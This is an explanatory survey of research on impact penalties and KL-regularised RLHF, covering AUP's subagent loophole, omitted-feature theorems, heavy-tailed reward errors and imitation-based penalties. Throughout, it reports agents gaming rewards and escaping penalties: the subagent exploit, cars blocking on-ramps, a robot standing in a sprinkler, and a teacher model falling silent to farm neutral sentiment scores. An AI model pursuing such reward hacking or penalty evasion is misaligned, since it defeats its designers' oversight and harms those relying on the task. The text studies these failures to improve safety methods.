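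In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner was less hopeful about impact measures for very advanced AI, for reasons that had little to do with subagents. He expected that even with a perfect penalty, competing firms would keep lowering its weight to get more out of their systems, until one went too far. He also doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to describe a safe agent. He has since added a warning to the post with the revised formula, saying that the post wrongly treats reward as a specification of an agent's goals rather than as a signal that shapes the agent during training.

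Whether an agent would find the subagent exploit depends on how it chooses its actions. Armstrong assumes an agent that works out the best policy for the penalised reward and follows it. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to build a working subagent by chance before training could reinforce the behaviour, but one that plans with a good model of the world could find the exploit without ever having tried it.

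Neither Armstrong nor Naiff and Goel, who reviewed the argument in 2023, report an experiment in which a trained agent found the exploit. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarks that agents in gridworlds can't build machines to act for them, so AUP's success there isn't evidence against the exploit either. In 2020, Krakovna believed that Armstrong was working on a gridworld version of the subagent problem. She also proposed a test without subagents, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do that and also take over the world, or do nothing. With a good penalty, the agent should put the strawberry on the plate and do nothing more at some value of λ, while with a bad one it would switch directly between taking over the world and doing nothing.

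The broader question of how an agent could get around an impact measure is still open, according to Naiff and Goel. They ask it about capable agents in general and about restricted systems such as language models. They also ask whether anyone can prove that a given system cannot get around its penalty.

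## Harm the measure leaves out: tall smokestacks and incomplete feature lists

A subagent escapes AUP because the formula covers only the agent's own abilities. If a formula covers only part of the harm, an agent may not need a subagent, because it can shift the harm to a part the formula leaves out. American power plants did something like this with their smokestacks in the 1970s.

### Tall smokestacks

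The EPA sets limits on the concentration of sulphur dioxide and other pollutants in the air, and monitors near the ground check whether an area meets them. If the air around a coal plant contained too much sulphur dioxide, the plant could remove sulphur from its smoke or release the smoke higher up.

Many plants built taller stacks. *Air Quality* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counts only two stacks above 500 feet (152 metres) in the country in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. At the end of 2010, 284 stacks of at least 500 feet were operating at 172 coal plants. Of these, 207 were under 700 feet, 63 were between 700 and 999 feet, and 14 were 1,000 feet or more. The tallest, at Rockport in Indiana, was 1,038 feet, 25 feet shorter than the Eiffel Tower.

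Smoke from a tall stack spreads out before it reaches the ground, so the concentration near the plant falls. But the stack removes no sulphur. Winds are generally faster higher up and carry the smoke further, and the sulphur dioxide has more time to turn into fine particles. The table uses invented numbers for a plant that produces 100 units of sulphur a year and has a local concentration limit of 3.

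| Plant | Local concentration | Sulphur emitted |
|---|---|---|
| Short stack | 10 | 100 |
| Tall stack | 2 | 100 |
| Short stack with a scrubber | 0.5 | 5 |

The last two plants both meet the limit, but only the one with a scrubber, which uses limestone or lime to capture sulphur, emits less of it. Scrubbers are expensive. GAO cites an estimate of $107 million to $165 million for equipping a typical 500-megawatt plant with controls for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles. In 2010, 56% of the boilers connected to tall stacks still had no scrubber.

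It is harder to say whether total harm stayed as high as before. People near the plants got cleaner air, and the experts GAO interviewed couldn't isolate the effect of stack height on pollution farther away. Weather matters too, and hot, fast gas from a short stack can rise higher than smoke from a tall one. But the EPA found that emissions from 31 eastern states and Washington, DC, were preventing states downwind from meeting their own limits.

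In 1977 Congress barred states from counting the benefit of excessive stack height when they set a plant's emission limit, though plants could still build stacks of any height. States can credit a stack only up to the height needed to stop nearby buildings from drawing the smoke down to the ground. One formula for this height takes the building's height and adds 1.5 times its height or width, whichever is smaller. For a building 200 feet high and 300 feet wide, this gives 200 + (1.5 × 200) = 500 feet, so the last 200 feet of a 700-foot stack earn no credit.

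In 1990, Congress created a trading programme that capped power plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions, with the goal of cutting annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. A taller stack doesn't reduce the tons emitted, so it can't help a plant meet the cap. But the cap doesn't account for where the sulphur lands, so a ton released upwind of a city counts the same as one released upwind of the ocean. The limits on concentration still apply, so each measure covers something the other misses.

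Scrubbers can also move harm instead of removing it. At a power plant, a scrubber turns the sulphur into a solid that the plant can sell or dispose of. Since 2020, ships worldwide have had to use fuel with no more than 0.5% sulphur, but they may burn higher-sulphur fuel if they clean the exhaust. Many use open-loop scrubbers, which spray seawater through the exhaust and discharge it into the sea. Seawater already contains a lot of sulphate, so the greater concern is the acidity, metals and oil residues in the discharge. Denmark and Sweden banned discharges from open-loop scrubbers in their territorial waters from July 2025. A ship can comply by switching to cleaner fuel in those waters and using its scrubber outside them.

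### Measuring billions of variables

One response to these omissions is to compare the world on far more variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or even billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Most of these matter little in themselves, but Armstrong and Levinstein include them because an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them.

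Write X for the AI being on, ¬X for it being off, and V for the complete list of values. The penalty is

R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|

The AI estimates how likely each possible combination of values v is with the AI on and with it off. The penalty is the largest difference between the two estimates. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only predicts them. Relying on predictions also keeps the penalty low for effects that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter's mood changes, and that one vote decides an election. The AI could not have predicted this, so its estimates with the AI on and off barely differ.

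The AI can change a variable that isn't on the list without penalty, as long as the change doesn't spread to a listed one. A plan to cover the Earth with factories would alter temperatures, light and prices almost everywhere. But if the AI poisoned a single village's well, perhaps no listed variable would change. Changes can also be too small to count. The formula sorts continuous variables into ranges, so if it rounds temperatures to whole degrees, a rise from 20.1 to 20.4 degrees has no effect on the penalty.

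Armstrong and Levinstein argue that each new variable makes a harmful plan harder to find, because the plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once. This is plausible while the AI affects the variables only as a by-product. But they add in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values. The list therefore has to prevent the AI from gaining that much power.

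The formula can also miss changes in the listed variables. Suppose 1,000 combinations of values are equally likely with the AI off, and 1,000 completely different combinations are equally likely with it on. The future is certain to be different, but no combination's probability has changed by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001. With billions of variables, the probability of any one combination could be far smaller. Adding up the differences would reveal the change, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work.

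They also consider a version that replaces the list of physical variables with a large set of utility functions, each a different way of valuing outcomes. Switching the AI on must make little expected difference to any of them. The set should cover whatever people might care about and include many other functions in case there are weaknesses nobody has thought of. The set is similar to the auxiliary rewards in AUP.

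### Saturation

A measure that covers the right things can still leave out further harm once it reaches its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein intend their penalty to keep growing with the AI's impact, but R is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. If the AI makes one combination of values certain when it would otherwise have been impossible, R is already 1, and the AI can do further damage without increasing the penalty.

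Unreachability reaches its maximum much sooner, after any irreversible act. In the Box gridworld, it is at its maximum on the longer, safe path as well as the short one, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent with 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracted 1 for each move.

Suppose the safe path takes two more steps after the push. With the starting-state baseline, the agent loses 1 for moving and β for the penalty at each of those steps, so the safe path scores 2 + 2β lower than the short one. Raising β gives the agent a stronger reason to trap the box. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses β once for either push, so the safe path still scores 2 lower, whatever the value of β. Krakovna and colleagues tried the same eight penalty weights as on the sushi belt, and none of them made unreachability work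 under any baseline.

Relative reachability and attainable utility can distinguish the pushes, because once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere or earn auxiliary rewards that depend on such states.

### What happens to features the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how bad the outcome can be when an objective leaves out some of what people value. In its model, a list of features describes the world, and people prefer more of each feature, other things being equal. Increasing any feature uses up some of a shared, limited budget, and each feature has a lowest possible value. A robot's proxy reward depends on only some of the features, and the robot gradually changes the world until that reward is as high as the budget allows.

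Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature included in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the robot had not yet reached the maximum.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, true value is x + y, and the budget requires

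2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The proxy counts only x. The table shows one path the robot could take from x = 3 and y = 3.

| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Robot has used the spare budget | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Robot takes resources from y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Robot takes more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
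| Proxy is at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the proxy and the true value rise together. By the last stage, the robot gives up one unit of y to gain 0.08 of x. In the best possible state, both features are at 3.32 and the true value is 6.64.

The loss here is limited because y can't fall below 0. If y could fall to −100, the true value would end near −96, since x can't exceed 4.32 no matter how far the robot lowers y.

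The second theorem generalises this. Its condition is that, for any level of true value, the states that reach this level within the budget form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Moving far enough in any direction then either exceeds the budget or pushes the true value below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can lead to an arbitrarily bad result, provided an omitted feature can fall low enough.

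The model's example is a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If the proxy includes only two of these, whichever two they are, optimising it eventually makes the total value lower than it was at the start.

### Holding the omitted features fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider a robot that must leave every omitted feature at its starting value. With those features fixed, the proxy measures the true value of the features it covers, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In the two-feature example, the robot stops at x = 3.58 and y = 3, with a true value of 6.58, which is close to the best possible.

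They present the result as theoretical support for impact penalties but say it will be hard to apply. The robot has to preserve a set of features that is probably large and that nobody has listed. A penalty that covers only some of them leaves the rest unprotected.

Suppose we add a third feature, z, that people value as much as the other two. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 28, and all three features start at 3, which uses 24 of the 28 units. The robot's task is to raise x to 4, which takes 8 more units, so it has to free 4 by lowering y, z or both.

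| What the penalty protects | x | y | z | Total loss in y and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the robot takes equally from both | 4 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.83 |
| Only y | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both y and z | 3.58 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With a heavy enough penalty on changes to y, the robot takes everything from z. The measured change falls to zero while the total loss rises from 0.83 to 1, which meets the test for gaming. When the penalty covers both y and z, the robot can't complete the task, and the designer learns that the task requires sacrificing some of y or z.

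But protecting only y can still be better than protecting nothing. Suppose the robot has to make x as high as possible. Without a penalty, it reduces both y and z to 0, and the total value of the three features is 4.70. If the penalty protects y, only z falls to 0, and the total is 7.25. The incomplete penalty does harm in the earlier case because it redirects a limited amount of damage, but here the robot would have minimised z anyway.

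The theorems assume that lowering any feature frees resources the robot can use. This is reasonable for money, land or people's time. But breaking a vase that isn't in the robot's way frees nothing, so the robot has no reason to break it, even if the reward and the penalty both omit the vase.

### Neth's conditions for harmful optimisation

Neth accepts the first theorem but doubts that the second identifies the right condition. Compactness can hold even when optimisation helps. If the robot in the two-feature example starts at x = 2 and y = 2, the true value is 4, and maximising x raises it to 4.25. This is consistent with the second theorem, which guarantees harm only if y can fall low enough.

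Compactness also excludes cases in which optimisation clearly does harm, because it can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we rescale the true value to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than others, the robot still ends up in the same bad state, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. The robot then can't reach a best state, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimum. But it may still improve on the starting state, as it does from x = 2 and y = 2.

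Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that losing it would make the world worse than it is now, whatever the robot gained in exchange. If this holds, optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing. In the example, no state with y = 0 has a true value above 4.25, so a start at x = 3 and y = 3, with a value of 6, meets the condition, but a start at x = 2 and y = 2 does not.

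Actual Balance plausibly describes many real situations, since people have usually put some effort into things that nobody measures, but it isn't always true. If a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and takes the same resources to produce, trading all of x for y is an improvement, and a proxy that counts only y does no harm.

These results describe where optimisation ends and leave open how soon the harm begins. Neth therefore considers stopping the optimiser when true value starts to fall. In the table above, that would mean stopping at 6.58. But someone would have to notice the decline, which is difficult if its effects are delayed or occur in places nobody monitors.

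Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more ambitious method, in which a person keeps changing the proxy. At each stage, the proxy includes the features that gain the most and the least true value per unit of resources, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Under some further assumptions about the shape of the value and budget functions, this leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the person would need to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and that people use proxies because they can't do this.

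### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

A limited measure can still prevent a good deal of damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, whereas the earlier gridworld experiments had used several. This reward was not designed to protect the green patterns.

An agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected images of the grid. The researchers used these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each image into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network trained for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. The agent then trained on its actual task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing those estimates. The penalty weight λ rose gradually from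 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers compared this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. They scored damage to green patterns much as Wainwright and Eckersley had. Each task generally had four sets of eight randomly generated levels, with five training runs on each set. The table's last column describes an agent with a starting-state penalty like the one in the earlier SafeLife experiments.

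| Task | AUP: task reward compared with no penalty | AUP: side effects compared with no penalty | Starting-state penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% | similar side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, with spawners | 111% | 39% | usually earned no reward |
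| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | far fewer side effects, less reward |

AUP did worst at preventing damage in the removal task, where it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. In the creation task with more green patterns, it also earned less reward than the agent without a penalty. The starting-state penalty limited side effects well in the three tasks without spawners, where only the agent changes the green cells. In those tasks, the change it measured was close to the side effects the researchers scored.

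The reward in the main experiment came from a trained network, so it wasn't simply random. The researchers also tried a cruder reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a reduced image. With it, the agent avoided 48% of the side effects in levels with spawners and earned as much reward as under the main version of AUP. The cruder reward helped little in the other tasks.

The researchers explain this much as they explained the gridworld results: destroying patterns probably makes many goals harder at once, so measuring even one arbitrary goal reveals some of the damage. Using more goals as auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, so the researchers expected the same in SafeLife and were surprised by the results with four and eight.

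### Whether the result would survive stronger optimisation

The SafeLife result is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Their robot optimises until no further gain is possible, and it can turn every omitted feature into something useful. A SafeLife agent trains for only a few million steps, and the green patterns are mostly obstacles, so the agent gains little by destroying all of them. AUP only has to make it somewhat more careful around them.

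The main results also don't show whether the agents could cope with unfamiliar levels, because the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. In separate runs on the easier creation task, the average side-effect score rose from about 2.2 with eight levels to 3.9 when every episode used a new one, which was still better than with no penalty. Increasing λ to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, but at higher values they stopped moving altogether.

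A penalty based on one auxiliary number could in principle be gamed in many ways, because many different grids produce the same number. The network that estimates the number's attainable value also stays fixed while the agent trains against it, so a stronger optimiser might find actions that the network wrongly scores as harmless. Researchers could test this directly by training increasingly capable agents at the same λ and checking whether damage to green patterns rises while the measured change falls.

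AUP could miss distant harm even when the agent isn't looking for a weakness in the measure. The paper notes that effects far from the agent may not appear in its auxiliary values. If a power plant used AUP, sulphur that fell in another state would probably not affect the plant's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, so a taller stack would incur almost no penalty.

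## Staying close to a trusted policy: small divergence, large effect

Relative reachability needs a set of possible states, and AUP needs an estimate of what the agent could achieve after each action. Developers of language models usually have neither, so they penalise how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of an earlier model they trust, which is much easier to compute.

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then trains to score highly with the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that only maximises its score may exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which subtracts a penalty for divergence:

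E[r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the trusted policy, often the model just before RLHF. The formula has the same form as r − β·d, with KL divergence as the deviation measure d and the trusted policy as the baseline. But d now measures change in behaviour rather than change in the world, and a small change in behaviour can do a lot of damage.

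### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence of P from Q measures how much evidence an observation drawn from P gives, on average, that it came from P and not Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the trusted policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million, and the new policy with probability one in a hundred. The divergence is

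0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082

Disasters are now 10,000 times as frequent, but the divergence is only 0.082 nats. Training would produce the same divergence if it shifted a model from opening half its answers with "Hello" and half with "Hi" to opening 70% with "Hello". The formula weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the new probability, so even an enormous ratio adds little to the divergence if the event remains fairly rare.

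KL divergence still gives some protection. Making the disaster certain would take a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and if the trusted policy never caused the disaster, giving it any positive probability would make the divergence infinite. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, gives less protection. It is 0.2 for the change of greeting but only 0.01 for the disaster. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a limit on total variation, an optimiser raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward. This holds even if the trusted policy is perfect, so a wrong reward can still lead the optimiser to favour bad actions.

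The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the trusted policy gives a disastrous answer one time in a million, β is 0.1, and the reward model overrates that answer by 0.92 relative to all others. The error raises the odds of the disastrous answer by a factor of about e^9.2, or 10,000, to one in a hundred. If the error were twice as large, the model would give the disastrous answer 99% of the time.

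Doubling β to 0.2 would reduce the probability from one in 100 to about one in 10,000, so the original penalty in this example is too weak. But the designer doesn't know how large the reward model's errors are, and a larger β also limits what the model can learn from correct scores.

The same formula leaves some probability on every answer that the trusted policy might give, including the bad ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that under a KL penalty, once training is near its optimum, reducing bad outputs further therefore lowers the penalised reward.

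### Over-optimisation curves

Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of how much optimisation a nat allows. The model writes n answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Rank all possible answers on a scale u from 0 to 1. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ on this scale, and its divergence from a single random answer is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of about 60,000.

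Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how quality changes as the divergence grows. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, with a simpler proxy as the training target. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward at first rose like the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

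For reinforcement learning, their curve is

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d), with d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The gold reward peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and falls back to its starting value at ln d = a/b. Between those two points, d grows by a factor of e, and the divergence by e², or about 7.4. The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.4.

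| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward above the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 0 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table, so the designer sees no sign of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

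A KL penalty can keep training near the left of this curve, which is useful in ordinary RLHF. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The trusted model scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while a well-chosen KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81.

But the penalty may do little more than stopping training early would. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues saw no measurable improvement in gold reward when they added a penalty. The two results are compatible if the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves along the curve, which ending training sooner also does.

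### Small changes over many steps

The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that small differences in these probabilities can lead to very different states over a long run, a problem that is worse for agents than for chatbots.

One test environment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward represents the patient's health, but the proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, so the penalty on actions was small. Over time, though, the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

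They also prove that the problem is general, using a small world that includes a good state and a bad one. At each step in the good state, the agent may slip into the bad state, from which it never returns. The trusted policy slips with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, and the new policy is twice as likely to slip. The proxy wrongly rewards the bad state, though two other states keep it correlated with the true reward overall. The table follows an agent that starts in the good state, and later steps count less.

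| Discount factor γ | Chance of slipping, trusted and new | KL divergence per step in the good state | Share of time in the good state, trusted and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% and 20% | 0.044 | 53% and 36% |
| 0.99 | 1% and 2% | 0.0039 | 50% and 34% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.0004 | 50% and 33% |

As the horizon grows, the divergence per step shrinks towards zero, but the new policy still cuts the agent's time in the good state by about a third. For any fixed penalty weight, a long enough horizon makes the penalty smaller than the gain in proxy reward. The proof covers a family of divergences, so replacing KL with another measure of the difference between action probabilities wouldn't help.

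This proof averages the penalty over steps. In the example, the sum over the run doesn't vanish but is only about 0.13 nats, little more than the sum for the change of greeting.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages P(x)/Q(x) − 1 under the new distribution P. The change of greeting and the disaster have the same KL divergence, but their chi-squared divergences are 0.16 and about 100.

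This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. If we measure gains over the trusted policy in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square root is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.35 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.06, but a proxy gain of 0.2 does not guarantee any true gain. The guarantee also requires the new policy to visit only states and actions that the trusted policy sometimes visits. Laidlaw and colleagues add that in some environments the guaranteed gain can never be positive, even though better policies exist.

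They tested the method in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and unpenalised autonomous cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that highway traffic moved freely. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. In the gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best weight.

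| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
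| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the worst results everywhere, but in the glucose and pandemic environments it did so by keeping the agent about as good as the trusted policy. For glucose, nearly all the improvement came from comparing states. A KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9, while a chi-squared penalty on actions alone scored −74.8.

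Choosing the best weight requires the true reward, which a designer normally doesn't have. The formula for the recommended weight depends on the unknown correlation ρ. However, the new penalties worked over a wider range of weights. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework to make training more robust.

Nobody can calculate exactly how often a policy visits each state, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from, and estimate the divergence from its output. The policy therefore trains against a learned measure, but the researchers keep retraining the network as the policy changes, which should make it harder to fool than the fixed network in the SafeLife experiments.

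For a chatbot, the KL penalty is the same whether it compares states or actions, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The RLHF row differs only because chi-squared replaces KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once language models used tools or held long conversations. A command that deletes one folder may differ by a few characters from one that deletes a whole disk, and a penalty on the text of the command doesn't depend on what is on the disk.

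### Heavy-tailed errors

Raising β reduced the harm in the example of the overrated disaster, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a condition under which no β is large enough. The paper defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error. The condition is that U has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Heavy-tailed errors can make U heavy-tailed even if V is not.

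Suppose the average reward under the trusted policy is 0, and the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy could produce such rewards with probability 1/t and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 1 or more, because it gets a reward above t in one case out of t.

| Threshold t | Probability under the trusted policy | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence |
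|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 |

The reward gain stays the same while the penalty falls towards zero. If the new policy used a probability of 1/t^0.8 instead, the reward would grow without limit as t increases, and the divergence would still go to zero. So for any β, some policy has as high a penalised reward as we like, even though nearly all of its outputs are the same as the trusted policy's. If the extreme scores come from errors and true value has a light tail, this policy's average true value is close to that of the trusted policy.

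With a normal distribution, this trick is inefficient. Raising the average by one standard deviation through scores above 10 standard deviations would take about 5 nats of divergence, while shifting the whole distribution upwards takes only 0.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

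The same mathematics that shows how a heavy tail can waste optimisation also applies to harm. If the harm done by the trusted policy's outputs has a heavy tail, as a stock trader's losses may, another policy can diverge from it very little and still have an arbitrarily large expected harm. Whether training would find such a policy depends on whether the reward favours it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models selection instead of training, but we can convert its results to nats because keeping only the top fraction α of outputs gives a divergence of ln(1/α). Suppose the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. If the errors are normal, selection is safe up to about 25 nats. If the errors follow a power law and the goal is bounded, any selection beyond about 2 nats, which means keeping less than the top 14% of outputs, can do harm.

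When errors follow a power law, the larger the error an output needs, the further its error exceeds that minimum on average. For example, if the error's density falls as 1/x⁴, errors of at least x average 1.5x. Among outputs that measure at least 10, those with a true value of 1 need an error of at least 9 and measure 14.5 on average. Those with a true value of 0 need an error of at least 10 and measure 15 on average, so the worse outputs score higher on average.

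Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with the larger model, and then 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores for Llama's text were roughly normally distributed. The distribution for random text was less clear but consistent with a light tail.

Sampling rarely finds the most extreme outputs, so they also searched for sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 above the average for Llama's own text. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by only 0.026. They didn't search the whole space, which holds more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and they warn that future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails.

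Gao and colleagues saw quality decline, which is puzzling if errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think it declined because error and true value aren't independent. In their example, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors only on mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, and these errors have a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, because a large error is more likely than an equally large true value.

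A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. But a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### A model of a trusted person

In RLHF, the penalty keeps the new policy close to a trusted policy, which is a model trained to predict what people write. Developers trust certain people not to do terrible things, but the model only approximates those people.

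KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the person it imitates. Suppose the person would never cause the disaster, the imitator causes it with a probability of one in a million, and the new policy with a probability of one in a hundred. The imitator is an excellent model of the person, with a divergence of one millionth of a nat. The new policy is only 0.082 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes causes a disaster that the person never would.

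Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator will often leave such openings. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the data, giving more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. Take any program that predicts people's behaviour well, and write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximising the reward.
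2. Past data can't tell the two programs apart, so the imitator favours the original only because it is shorter.
3. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the variant keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.
4. Once the event happens, a policy can follow the variant for the rest of its life at a total divergence of at most about 14 nats.

It doesn't matter how well the people in the data behaved. More data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

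No real language model is such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. The trusted policy was Mixtral playing the teacher.

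They first tried an ordinary per-token penalty but couldn't find a suitable weight. Once the agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and with a higher weight it never learnt anything. They then built the agent so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

When allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats, the teacher learnt to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent added little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. When allowed only 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably.

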